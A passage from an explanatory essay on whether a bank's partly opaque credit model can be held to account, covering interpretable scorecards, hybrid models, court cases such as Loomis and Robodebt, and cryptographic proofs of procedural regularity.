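A lender could test this fairly cheaply, since it already writes to people it refuses. It could give everyone the reasons the law requires, then randomly add a counterfactual to some letters and a copy of the applicant's file to others. Over the next few years, it would count how many people in each group reapplied, got a loan and repaid it, or won a complaint. To learn whether explanations make people accept wrong decisions, it would also need refusals that it later found to be wrong, some of which it could identify from corrected credit records. For example, it could find applicants whose files had contained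 someone else's missed payment and compare how often those who received each version of the letter had objected.

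## Would using only interpretable models solve the problem?

Ana's bank could avoid most of these difficulties by dropping the residual and lending on the postcard rule alone. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should do much the same wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, which serves as the explanation.

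### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

If a simple formula gave the same output as an opaque model for every possible applicant, a lender could use the formula and discard the model. If the lender still needs the model, the two must give different outputs for at least one possible applicant. As Rudin points out, an explanation that matches 90% of a model's decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and people can't tell which group their own decision falls in.

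Matching the outputs isn't enough either. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, with a simple formula that included race, and accused the tool of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Such a formula could lead someone to tell a defendant, "You are high risk because you are Black", when the tool had used only age and past arrests.

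This argument applies to explanations that imitate a model, and counterfactuals don't. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for Ana. If she had the whole formula, she could work that out herself.

### Two kinds of model a person can follow

The postcard rule is a scorecard, a short list of facts with points attached. Rudin gives an example with five lines that estimates whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. People get one point if they have at least two earlier arrests and another if they are 18 to 24 when released, and they lose a point if they are 40 or older. Total scores run from −1 to 4, and the percentages printed on the card fit this formula:

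risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with exactly two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%.

The card looks like something a prison officer might have jotted down, but a computer chose the lines and the points by minimising

average prediction error on past cases + λ × number of lines on the card

The points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, and λ sets how much a line must improve the predictions to be included. With 20 facts to choose from, there are more than 10²⁶ possible cards. Specialised programs can find the best card, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of facts. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker but tends to give a less accurate card.

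A generalised additive model is more flexible. It replaces the fixed number of points per unit with a curve for each input, and can include a few terms for pairs of inputs:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(savings) + f₃(missed payments) + f₄(income, savings)

For example, the income curve could rise steeply up to €50,000 and then level off. The bank can print each curve as a chart and each pair as a grid. Suppose the grid for income and savings subtracts 12 points when someone earns more than €32,000 but has saved less than €5,000. If the rest of the model matched the postcard rule, Ben would score 560 − 12 = 548. The bank would still refuse him, but it could tell him that his savings were low for his income.

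### Ana's letter without the residual

If the bank lent on the postcard rule alone, it could write to Ana:

> We refused your application because you scored 520 points and needed 550. Everyone starts with 400. You gained 120 for your income of €30,000 and 20 for your savings of €4,000, and you lost 20 for one missed payment. Each extra €1,000 of income adds 4 points, and each extra €1,000 of savings adds 5. If the missed payment isn't yours, please tell us. Without it, you would have scored 540.

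This account of the calculation is complete. Ana can check every figure and see that another €7,500 of income or €6,000 of savings would be enough. Under the full model, she needed a raise of €11,250 to be sure. Ben would score 560 and get his loan.

A loan officer could also consider facts that aren't on file. If Ana missed the payment while she was in hospital, the officer could see that it lost her exactly 20 points and that ignoring it would still leave her 10 short. Judges who use COMPAS have a harder task because its score doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. They have to combine that with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

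### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

Without the residual, about 350 of every 10,000 decisions would change. The bank will worry that it would then make worse loans. Rudin's reply depends on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Turbal and colleagues define it as

all models whose error ≤ the lowest achievable error + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. A bank has only so many past borrowers, and many quite different models may fit their records almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, Rudin argues, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. One sign of a large set is that very different training methods all end up about equally accurate.

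This makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't prove that one exists. A thousand neural networks might recognise photographs equally well even though none of them is readable. The bank has to search for a simple model and test it.

Searching for an interpretable model can improve the predictions. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the machine-learning methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them.

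### What the comparisons show

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as opaque ones on that data.

Recent results are less favourable to the simplest models. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). Like Alcarva, they measured how often a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a borrower who repaid.

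| | All 14 datasets | Only 750 borrowers per dataset | Only 1 borrower in 400 defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| TabPFN-3 (tabular foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.718 |

The last two columns cover smaller groups of datasets, so their figures are best compared within each column. Overall, out of every hundred pairs, logistic regression correctly ordered 3.5 fewer than CatBoost and about five fewer than TabPFN-3. On datasets with few borrowers or few defaults, it roughly matched CatBoost but still did worse than TabPFN-3.

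A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has already been trained on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. The lender gives it the records of past borrowers and a new application, and it makes a prediction without further training. The earlier training weakens the Rashomon argument, which assumes that every model learns only from the lender's own records. It also makes the prediction harder to explain, because the prediction may reflect patterns from the earlier tables as well as the lender's customers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers still understand very little about how such models make predictions.

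Baesens and colleagues didn't test additive models, whose curves can capture patterns that logistic regression misses, so interpretable models may lose less accuracy than the table suggests. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite an earlier comparison that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own study compared interpretable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and found that none was consistently best, so a bank would have to try several. It could also use a foundation model to build an interpretable model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model in a single step.

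Simple models do well at predicting reoffending. Rudin describes a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. If staff mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

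This comparison is limited evidence because COMPAS is secret but probably not complicated. Rudin cites better evidence from studies in which interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning did. Rudin also cites work on medical records in which logistic regression performed identically to deep neural networks, giving a study of type 2 diabetes as the example.

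In all these cases, the data comes as a table of meaningful facts. Even with such data, additive models perform worse than more flexible ones when outcomes depend on many inputs in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains. To find out how much its residual improves predictions, Ana's bank would have to compare models on its own borrowers. Rudin proposes making companies report how accurate interpretable alternatives were, or even banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well.

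### Pictures and letters

Nobody can write a useful scorecard for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's colleagues built a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those in training pictures of that species. These networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. A person can follow the addition but not how the network calculated that two throats were alike. As with side channels in concept bottleneck models, most of the computation can remain unexplained even when the last step is readable.

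Language models have no interpretable equivalent. The second lender's model reads whole applications, and no scorecard could process the letters in them. The lender could instead have the language model extract specific facts, such as income and the reason for a missed payment, and let a scorecard make the decision. The extraction would still be opaque, but Ana could check the extracted facts against her letter. The scorecard would miss any other useful information in the letter, but her writing style would no longer directly affect the decision.

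### What a readable formula leaves open

The three-rule model for reoffending is as transparent as a model can be, and it predicts that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested. He can see exactly why, and he has good grounds to object to a court treating him as dangerous because of his age and sex. Arrests also depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop, and publishing the rules doesn't show that arrest is the right thing to predict.

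Ana's letter has similar limits. It shows that a missed payment takes off 20 points but not why it should take off 20 instead of 10. It can't show whether the missed payment was really hers, though it gives her a chance to notice a mistake. The bank also based its points on people it had already lent to, who may differ from those it refused.

A formula that its makers can read may still confuse the person it affects. Górski warns that people who receive formulas and weights may not see how these relate to their own situation, and that even logistic regression takes some expertise to understand. An additive model with 20 curves and a dozen grids would be too hard for most applicants to follow.

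Decisions made by some long models can still be explained briefly. In Rudin's example, a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having at least four bad past accounts, or having both a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts. Even if the list has hundreds of conditions, an applicant who meets one needs to see only that one to know why the lender refused. But an applicant may meet several, and if the lender mentions only one, fixing that one won't be enough to get the loan.

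The Rashomon set also causes a problem of its own. Because income and savings tend to rise together, the bank might find a second rule that predicts defaults just as well:

score = 400 + 3 × income + 9 × savings − 20 × missed payments

The average applicant scores 600 under both rules, but the two rules treat some people differently:

| | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Postcard rule | Second rule |
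|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | €35,000 | €4,000 | 0 | 560, approved | 541, refused |
| Another applicant | €25,000 | €9,000 | 0 | 545, refused | 556, approved |

If the bank used the second rule, it could show Ben every step of his refusal. He could still ask why it hadn't chosen the equally accurate rule that would have approved him. Rudin welcomes having many good models, because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense. But the bank can't defend its choice to Ben by citing accuracy, so it needs another reason, such as the second rule's better treatment of disadvantaged groups.

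### Using the opaque model only for hard cases

A hybrid model sends some cases to a simple set of rules and the rest to an opaque model. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, trained hybrids on three datasets. On the two about employment and income, simple rules could handle about 70% of people with no loss of accuracy. On the third, COMPAS, a hybrid was more accurate than the opaque model alone. This may be because simple rules are less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

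That COMPAS hybrid had three rules, which decided 42.7% of cases. The rules predicted that people aged 30 or over with no more than three earlier crimes would not reoffend, and that people aged 24 to 30 with more than five would. An opaque random forest made the predictions for everyone else. None of the rules covers anyone under 24, so a 40-year-old with no record would get a clear reason for the prediction, but a 20-year-old with no record would not.

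Ana's bank could build a hybrid without changing any decisions. The residual can't change the decision for anyone whose explained part is below 535 or at least 565, so the bank could use the postcard rule alone for them and run the full model only for the rest. About 86% of applicants, including Ana, would get a decision based entirely on a rule they could read. The other 14% would be people close to the threshold, like Ben.

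*Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) suggests giving people whose decisions come from the opaque part a post-hoc explanation, which would have all the usual weaknesses of such explanations. Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts could check the opaque decisions, which takes less time when fewer decisions are opaque. At Ana's bank, loan officers would have to review about 1,400 of every 10,000 files, but they still couldn't tell Ben what his −15 meant.

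## Does an unexplained residual defeat accountability?

If a regulator asks Ana's bank why it refused Ben, the bank can account for 560 points. It has to admit that it doesn't know why the model took off another 15. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires the bank to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. Someone who thinks the residual makes this impossible could make three claims:

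1. The bank can't explain the refusal, so Ben has no reasons he can use to plan or to defend himself.
2. A forum can't judge the refusal, because unlawful grounds could be hidden in the 15 points.
3. Nobody can fairly impose consequences on the bank, because it couldn't have known why its model would refuse him.

Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Reasons to plan with and reasons to object

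The best-known philosophical defence of a right to explanation, Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K., who never learns the charge or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh points out that K. can't obey rules he doesn't know, contest a verdict he doesn't understand or have any say in what the rules should be. She calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need it wherever they can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over their lives, including private companies that control access to something as important as credit.

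For people to have a right to explanations, explanations must serve an important interest and protect it better than the alternatives would, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject. One alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness without an explanation. Kyle Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on the personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people without a lawyer in the family would have complained. A job applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant before she can object.

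To plan, people instead need to know what they would generally have to do to get the result they want. Ben's bank can promise him a loan if he earns another €1,250, so he can plan around the 15 points without understanding them, even though he can't dispute whatever produced them.

Vredenburgh would also let institutions use models that are too complex to explain accurately, in most cases, if they describe them with simpler, approximately true rules and people get free experts to help them. The postcard rule is a good description of this kind for Ana, but it would have approved Ben. Vredenburgh is stricter when the stakes are high and an institution is handing out harms or entitlements, where the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to learn how to meet the rules. She thinks American law treats credit as an entitlement, but Ben's bank could still pass this test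 because it can tell him how to qualify. Her argument helps him more with his next application than with this refusal. For the refusal, his best hope may be the free expert, who could hear from many people like him and spot an unfair pattern that none of them could see alone.

### Testing for unlawful grounds without reading them

Suppose the residual really does average +8 for men and −8 for women. Nobody could find this by reading the model, but anyone with the scores and the applicants' sex could find it by subtraction. Across all applicants, the residual has a variance of 75. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, the difference between the two averages would therefore typically vary by chance by no more than about

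√(75/100 + 75/100) ≈ 1.2 points

A difference of 16 points would be unmistakable. Krishnan argues more generally that records of outcomes are enough to identify bias, even if nobody can explain the model (summarised in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*).

The test is weaker for small groups. If only five applicants share some combination of age, sex and ethnicity, their average residual could easily differ from zero by 4 points by chance, so an average of −8 would be suspicious but not conclusive. An examiner who checked all 1,023 combinations of ten characteristics would expect about 50 to look at least that suspicious by chance. The bank may also lack the data for the test, because Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking about an applicant's sex, with exceptions such as mortgages.

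The residual can therefore hide an unlawful ground from Ben, who sees only his own file, and perhaps from anyone examining a very small group. But it can't reliably hide discrimination against a large group from a forum that has the records.

### Scores that nobody could check

American courts have had to decide whether public bodies may rely on scores that the people affected can't verify. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a score that estimated how much they had improved their pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS, the company that produced the scores, kept its method secret even from the school district, and the district did nothing to verify the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the computer code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores. To correct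 a mistake about one teacher, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all the teachers, which could have changed other teachers' scores.

The federal judge rejected the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the US Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. But he let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy. The two sides settled before the trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while nobody could verify them.

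The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more lenient the year before. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighed his answers. The owner of COMPAS treated that weighting as a trade secret.

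The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the facts that went into the scores and that the judge had other grounds for it. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing scores must warn judges about the scores' limitations. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers.

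Both cases concerned public bodies and secret methods, so neither settles what a private bank may do with a model that nobody can fully explain, but their reasoning is still useful. The Houston judge wanted teachers to have some way of catching a miscalculated score. Ana's bank could satisfy him, because an independent examiner could rerun Ben's file and get 545 again. This would prove that the bank had done the sum correctly, but not that the −15 reflected anything about Ben. The Wisconsin court cared more about whether the score had decided the case. If we apply its rule to the residual, Ana's refusal stands because the explained part was enough to refuse her, but Ben's doesn't because the residual alone turned an approval into a refusal.

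The Wisconsin rule also has a practical weakness. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. Nobody could test his claim by having him sentence Loomis again without the scores.

### Could the bank plead ignorance?

We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this condition can fail for machines that keep learning while in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do. He concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

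The bank, by contrast, fixed the numbers in its model before Ben applied, and it can see his score before it sends him a letter. It doesn't know why his residual is −15, but it knows he would have got the loan without it. It could also have predicted how often this would happen. The residual reverses roughly 350 decisions in 10,000, and about 190 of those are refusals. Not knowing the cause doesn't excuse the bank, just as a driver who knows his brakes fail at one stop in fifty can't excuse a crash by saying he doesn't know which part is faulty.

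A responsibility gap could still open if the residual contained a harmful pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed, because it would be unfair to blame the bank for not finding it. A lender whose model kept updating itself without any checks would come closer to Matthias's case, although it would have chosen to run the model that way. But Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't depend on blame. A regulator could still make a blameless bank defend its choice of model, reconsider Ben's application and stop using the residual.

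### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often can't say why their methods work, although the claims tested so far assume that a decision-maker ought to be able to. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of paracetamol, which people have used and trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that where the underlying causes aren't understood, doctors shouldn't prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one. Patients could otherwise suffer from missed diseases or unnecessary tests. The bank could defend the residual in the same way, by showing that it helps predict who will default.

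Buijsman connects this argument to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A system of criminal trials is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure, even if the verdict is wrong. By this standard, the bank might owe Ben only a good procedure.

The comparison with medicine sets a higher standard than the bank may like. The evidence that paracetamol works comes from comparing people who took it with similar people who didn't. The bank would likewise have to compare its predictions with and without the residual. It also doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so to test its refusals this way, it would have to lend to some people like Ben whom it would otherwise refuse.

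Durán and Jongsma put reliability first but, as Buijsman describes their view, also require the basis of a prediction to make sense to experts. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this requirement even if it scored well on a test, because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality. Nobody knows what Ben's −15 is based on, so no expert can say whether the basis is sensible.

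The two cases also differ in who benefits. Patients take paracetamol for their own benefit and can refuse it. Ben bears the burden of a residual whose accuracy mainly benefits the bank, and he had no say in whether the bank used it.

Buijsman's own objection is that an accurate tool doesn't always lead to accurate decisions when people have the final say. In one study he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, mostly because they stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The better tool seems to have made the recruiters put in less effort.

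This is good evidence against judging a tool by its accuracy alone, though it doesn't show that explanations would have helped. It also matters less for Ana's bank, where software applies the threshold and nobody can ignore the score. Buijsman wants a person to be able to explain the final decision without referring to the tool, but he doesn't conclude that institutions should ban opaque tools from high-stakes decisions. A loan officer could explain Ana's decision that way, but not Ben's, because his file would pass under the postcard rule.

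### Is the demand a double standard?

For generations, bank managers refused people loans without explaining exactly how they had decided, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own reasons. John Zerilli and colleagues therefore asked in 2019 whether critics hold algorithms to a double standard. They argued that we should expect from machines the kind of explanation we accept from people, who give their reasons without describing their brains.

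Vredenburgh would reply that her standard is the same for human and machine decisions. Josef K.'s court is entirely human, and she thinks it owes him an explanation too. Equal treatment could mean demanding more of bank managers, such as written rules and records of how they applied them. British guidance on workplace discipline already expects both of employers.

There are also differences between people and models that could justify treating them differently:

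| | A loan officer | The bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom one odd habit affects | The applicants that officer sees | Everyone who applies |
| Second opinion within the bank | A colleague may decide differently | Every branch gets the same score |
| Questions | The officer can listen to new facts and give reasons, though perhaps not the real ones | The model accepts only the inputs it was built for |
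| Repeating the decision | The officer remembers the file | The bank can rerun it thousands of times, changing one fact each time |

An unexplained residual is more worrying than an officer's hunch because one model can affect many decisions in the same way. If several lenders bought the same model, they could all refuse Ben because of the same 15 points. Vredenburgh notes that personalised explanations would matter less if the government required banks to use several different scoring models. Another bank's model might then score Ben higher.

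Automation also deprives people of the chance to argue their case in person, as the political theorist Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency*. An officer who heard that Ana had been in hospital could take that into account, but the model has no input for it.

An advantage of the model is that its decisions can be rerun. If Ana suspects that an officer turned her down for being a woman, nobody can show that officer the same file with a man's name on it and expect him to judge it as if for the first time. A model that used names could be tested this way in seconds. It is reasonable to demand such tests of a model, though nobody could demand them of a person, because they are possible and easy to run. But the bank can't excuse a model's unexplained decisions by saying that people's decisions are also hard to explain, since a manager's hunch would also be a poor reason for refusing Ben.

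### Judging the outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, sees three obstacles to a right to explanation. Institutions may be unable to find out which factors made a difference to a complex model's decision. People often want to know the reasons for a decision, and a machine doesn't have reasons as a person does. Finally, the right would subject banks and other institutions to far more scrutiny than their human employees faced.

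Her example of a refused mortgage shows why finding a factor that made a difference may not be enough. A bank tells an applicant that a short loan history counted against them. The bank might use loan history because a long one shows that someone borrows responsibly, or because it tends to go with being well off. Only the second reason would raise the suspicion that the bank is entrenching inequality, and the applicant can't tell which it is. In Ben's case, the bank knows that the residual made the difference, but it lacks any reason why the residual should count.

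Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object without knowing how it does so. She concedes that it is unclear how well this would protect an individual's autonomy. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also reject a general right to an explanation. They argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to give people what they need. Sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo doubt that laypeople can interpret algorithmic explanations and want independent institutions to vouch for models, much as regulators do for medicines.

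The hard cases are a much smaller share of applicants than of refusals. The residual causes about 190 refusals per 10,000 applicants, which is less than 2%. But on the same assumptions the bank refuses only about 2,000 of those applicants, so the residual causes roughly one refusal in eleven. This makes it harder to dismiss people like Ben as rare exceptions, but it doesn't refute Karlan and Kugelberg, because many of the refusals caused by the residual may be justified and other checks might catch some of the rest.

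The bank also has less work to do than it seems. Explaining the −15 might be impossible, but finding everyone in Ben's position takes one subtraction per file. Some decisions need little explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light, for whom a simple description of what happened is enough. Ana's refusal is similar because the facts on her file and the postcard rule settle it. The bank could reserve its more demanding efforts for people like Ben.

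Other philosophers think that good outcomes can't settle the matter, however easy they are to measure. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw's *The Right to Justification* (2025) maintains that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. If that is right, statistics about 10,000 applicants don't justify the decision about Ben. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people a duty of consideration, and that automated systems sometimes violate it. Huang and Grote themselves object that the critics' proposals leave out the individual's agency, because experts would protect Ben but he couldn't do anything for himself.

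Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, suggest a middle position. They want an algorithm to help people understand why its decision is correct, which they think serves fairness, contestation and planning better than transparency about how it works. Suppose the bank told Ben that, among past borrowers with explained parts like his, those with full scores below 550 had defaulted more often. That would be a reason to refuse him, based on how other people behaved, like the reason for taking 20 points off Ana.

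But Ben still wouldn't know what he has in common with the people who defaulted, so he couldn't reply as Ana can. The bank's statistics would work better as a defence before a regulator than as an answer to him. Pamuk would welcome the focus on the wider public. She wants governments to justify whole systems by standards that citizens set politically, and to say who is responsible for how a system distributes benefits and burdens. A government could do this without explaining anyone's 15 points, but citizens might still decide that unexplained points shouldn't count against people.

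### Robodebt

An Australian welfare scheme shows that accountability can fail even when there is no unexplained residual. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim benefits it thought it had overpaid. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Their income for the year was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and send them a demand for repayment. They then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

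The rule fits in one sentence, and Vredenburgh points out that campaigns to publicise it let people correct mistaken debts without knowing the details of their own case. This supports her view that knowing a general rule is often enough for individuals to defend themselves. But the government kept using averaging to issue debts to other people even after members of a tribunal that reviews government decisions began ruling, in 2017, that averaging didn't prove a debt existed. The government didn't appeal, and few people heard about the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

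The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had claimed such debts from more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law.

Everyone who looked at Robodebt could see how it worked and why it was wrong. The tribunal could judge individual debts but couldn't stop the government from repeating the mistake, and for years nobody who could stop it did. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that an explanation isn't sufficient for accountability. But it doesn't suggest that explanations are unnecessary, since being able to read the rule let the tribunal reject the debts so confidently.

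### When the residual matters

Ana was so far below the threshold that no residual could have changed the decision, so a forum can judge her refusal as if the bank had used only the postcard rule. Ben was close enough to the threshold for the residual to decide his case, so anyone defending his refusal has to justify the residual.

Whether the bank has a defence depends on what the residual is. If it is noise, the bank in effect refused Ben at random and can't appeal to accuracy. If it follows a real pattern that predicts default, the bank can defend its policy to a regulator. If that pattern puts women at a disadvantage, accuracy may not be enough to defend the policy. The bank has to find out which of these is true before it can claim a defence, and it can test for all of them without being able to put the residual into words.

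It also matters who loses out because of the residual. Using it leads the bank to refuse about 190 people per 10,000 whom it would approve under the postcard rule, and to approve about 160 whom it would refuse under that rule. The bank could let the residual help applicants but never hurt them, by approving everyone who reached 550 either with it or without it. Ben would get his loan, and the bank would take on the risk of about 190 extra loans per 10,000 applicants that its model scores slightly below 550. The bank could then state a reason for every refusal. This still wouldn't be perfectly fair. Of two applicants with an explained part of 545, one might get the loan because of a residual of +10 while the other was refused with −5, and the bank couldn't explain the difference.

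Finally, the bank chose to use the residual. A doctor who prescribes paracetamol usually has no equally good painkiller that researchers understand completely. The bank had the postcard rule, and could have looked for a readable model that was more accurate than that rule. If it looked and found that every readable model led to many more bad loans, a forum can weigh that against refusing people like Ben for reasons nobody can state. If it never made the comparison, it has no good defence of his refusal, and the complexity of its model doesn't excuse that.

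## What can hold a decision-maker to account where explanation stops?

Ana's bank can't tell a court what produced Ben's −15, so the court needs another way to examine that number. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) compares explanation with two alternatives. One is a theoretical guarantee, a mathematical proof that a system always behaves in a certain way. People trust encryption on this basis. The other is statistical evidence from many cases, which can show whether a lender approves men more often than women with similar finances.

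They prefer a guarantee wherever someone can state both the problem and its solution exactly, which is rare. Statistics suit problems where people agree on what counts as a bad outcome and can tolerate waiting until enough have occurred to count. Explanation is most useful when the goals are unclear or the inputs may be wrong.

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kortz were fairly optimistic about explanation. They expected that small changes to a file would seldom cause large, erratic changes in the output, so testing altered copies would reveal the main factors. Later experiments with LIME and SHAP showed how badly summaries built from such tests can mislead. Doshi-Velez and Kortz also suggested that regulators could let a system go unexplained in the few cases that need more complex logic. At Ana's bank, those cases are people like Ben, so the two alternatives to explanation matter more for him than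 for Ana.

### Proving that the bank followed its own procedure

Ben might suspect that someone at the bank took off the 15 points by hand. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, show how the bank could rule this out while keeping its model secret. The bank would have to prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that it fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to everyone.

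The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before taking applications, the bank runs its whole model through a standard calculation that produces a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the bank can't find a different model that produces the same one. If Ben sues, a judge can order the bank to hand over the model and check that it produces the published code.

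The second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank would publish three commitments:

- A, to its model
- B, to Ben's file
- C, to Ben's result, a score of 545 and a refusal

The bank would then publish a proof that applying A to B gives C. Ben could check the proof with software without learning anything about the model. If every applicant's proof refers to the same A, the bank used one model for everyone.

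Ben would then know that the −15 came from a model the bank had committed to before he applied. He wouldn't know whether the deduction was lawful or sensible, and Kroll and colleagues are clear that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule a good one. The proof would also still be valid if his file contained somebody else's missed payment.

A third tool, software verification, proves that a program has some property for every possible input. Ana's bank could use it to guarantee that the residual never exceeds 15 points, a limit its promises to applicants depend on. The bank could add a line of code that cuts any larger residual down to 15, then prove that the limit holds for every file. A court would still not know what the residual responds to, but it would know the residual's maximum size.

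These proofs have become more practical for the kind of model that banks use. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes one for XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting. A lender could prove that it trained its model as it claims, on data it had committed to, without revealing the data or the model. The second lender, which uses a language model, is worse off. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but proofs for the most advanced models take far more time and computing power than is commercially viable. None of the four vendors in the study offers such proofs.

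A valid proof can also mislead. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certificate may not hold for new applicants if the model's maker already knew the test data, so auditors need fresh data. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) go further in *Don't Trust the Process*, arguing that technical verification in general rests on unexamined assumptions, which leave loopholes for dishonest companies.

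### Measuring what the residual does to a group

A gap between men and women much smaller than the 16 points imagined earlier takes more care to detect. Suppose an auditor draws the files of 400 men and 400 women at random, subtracts the postcard rule's score from each final score, and averages what is left. The women's residuals average −1.5 and the men's +1.5, a gap of 3 points. The margin of error is

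1.96 × √(75/400 + 75/400) ≈ 1.2 points

Here 75 is the variance of the residual, and 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true gap in 95% of such samples. The true gap is therefore probably between 1.8 and 4.2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. For a margin of m points, the auditor needs about

2 × 75 × (1.96 ÷ m)² files of each sex

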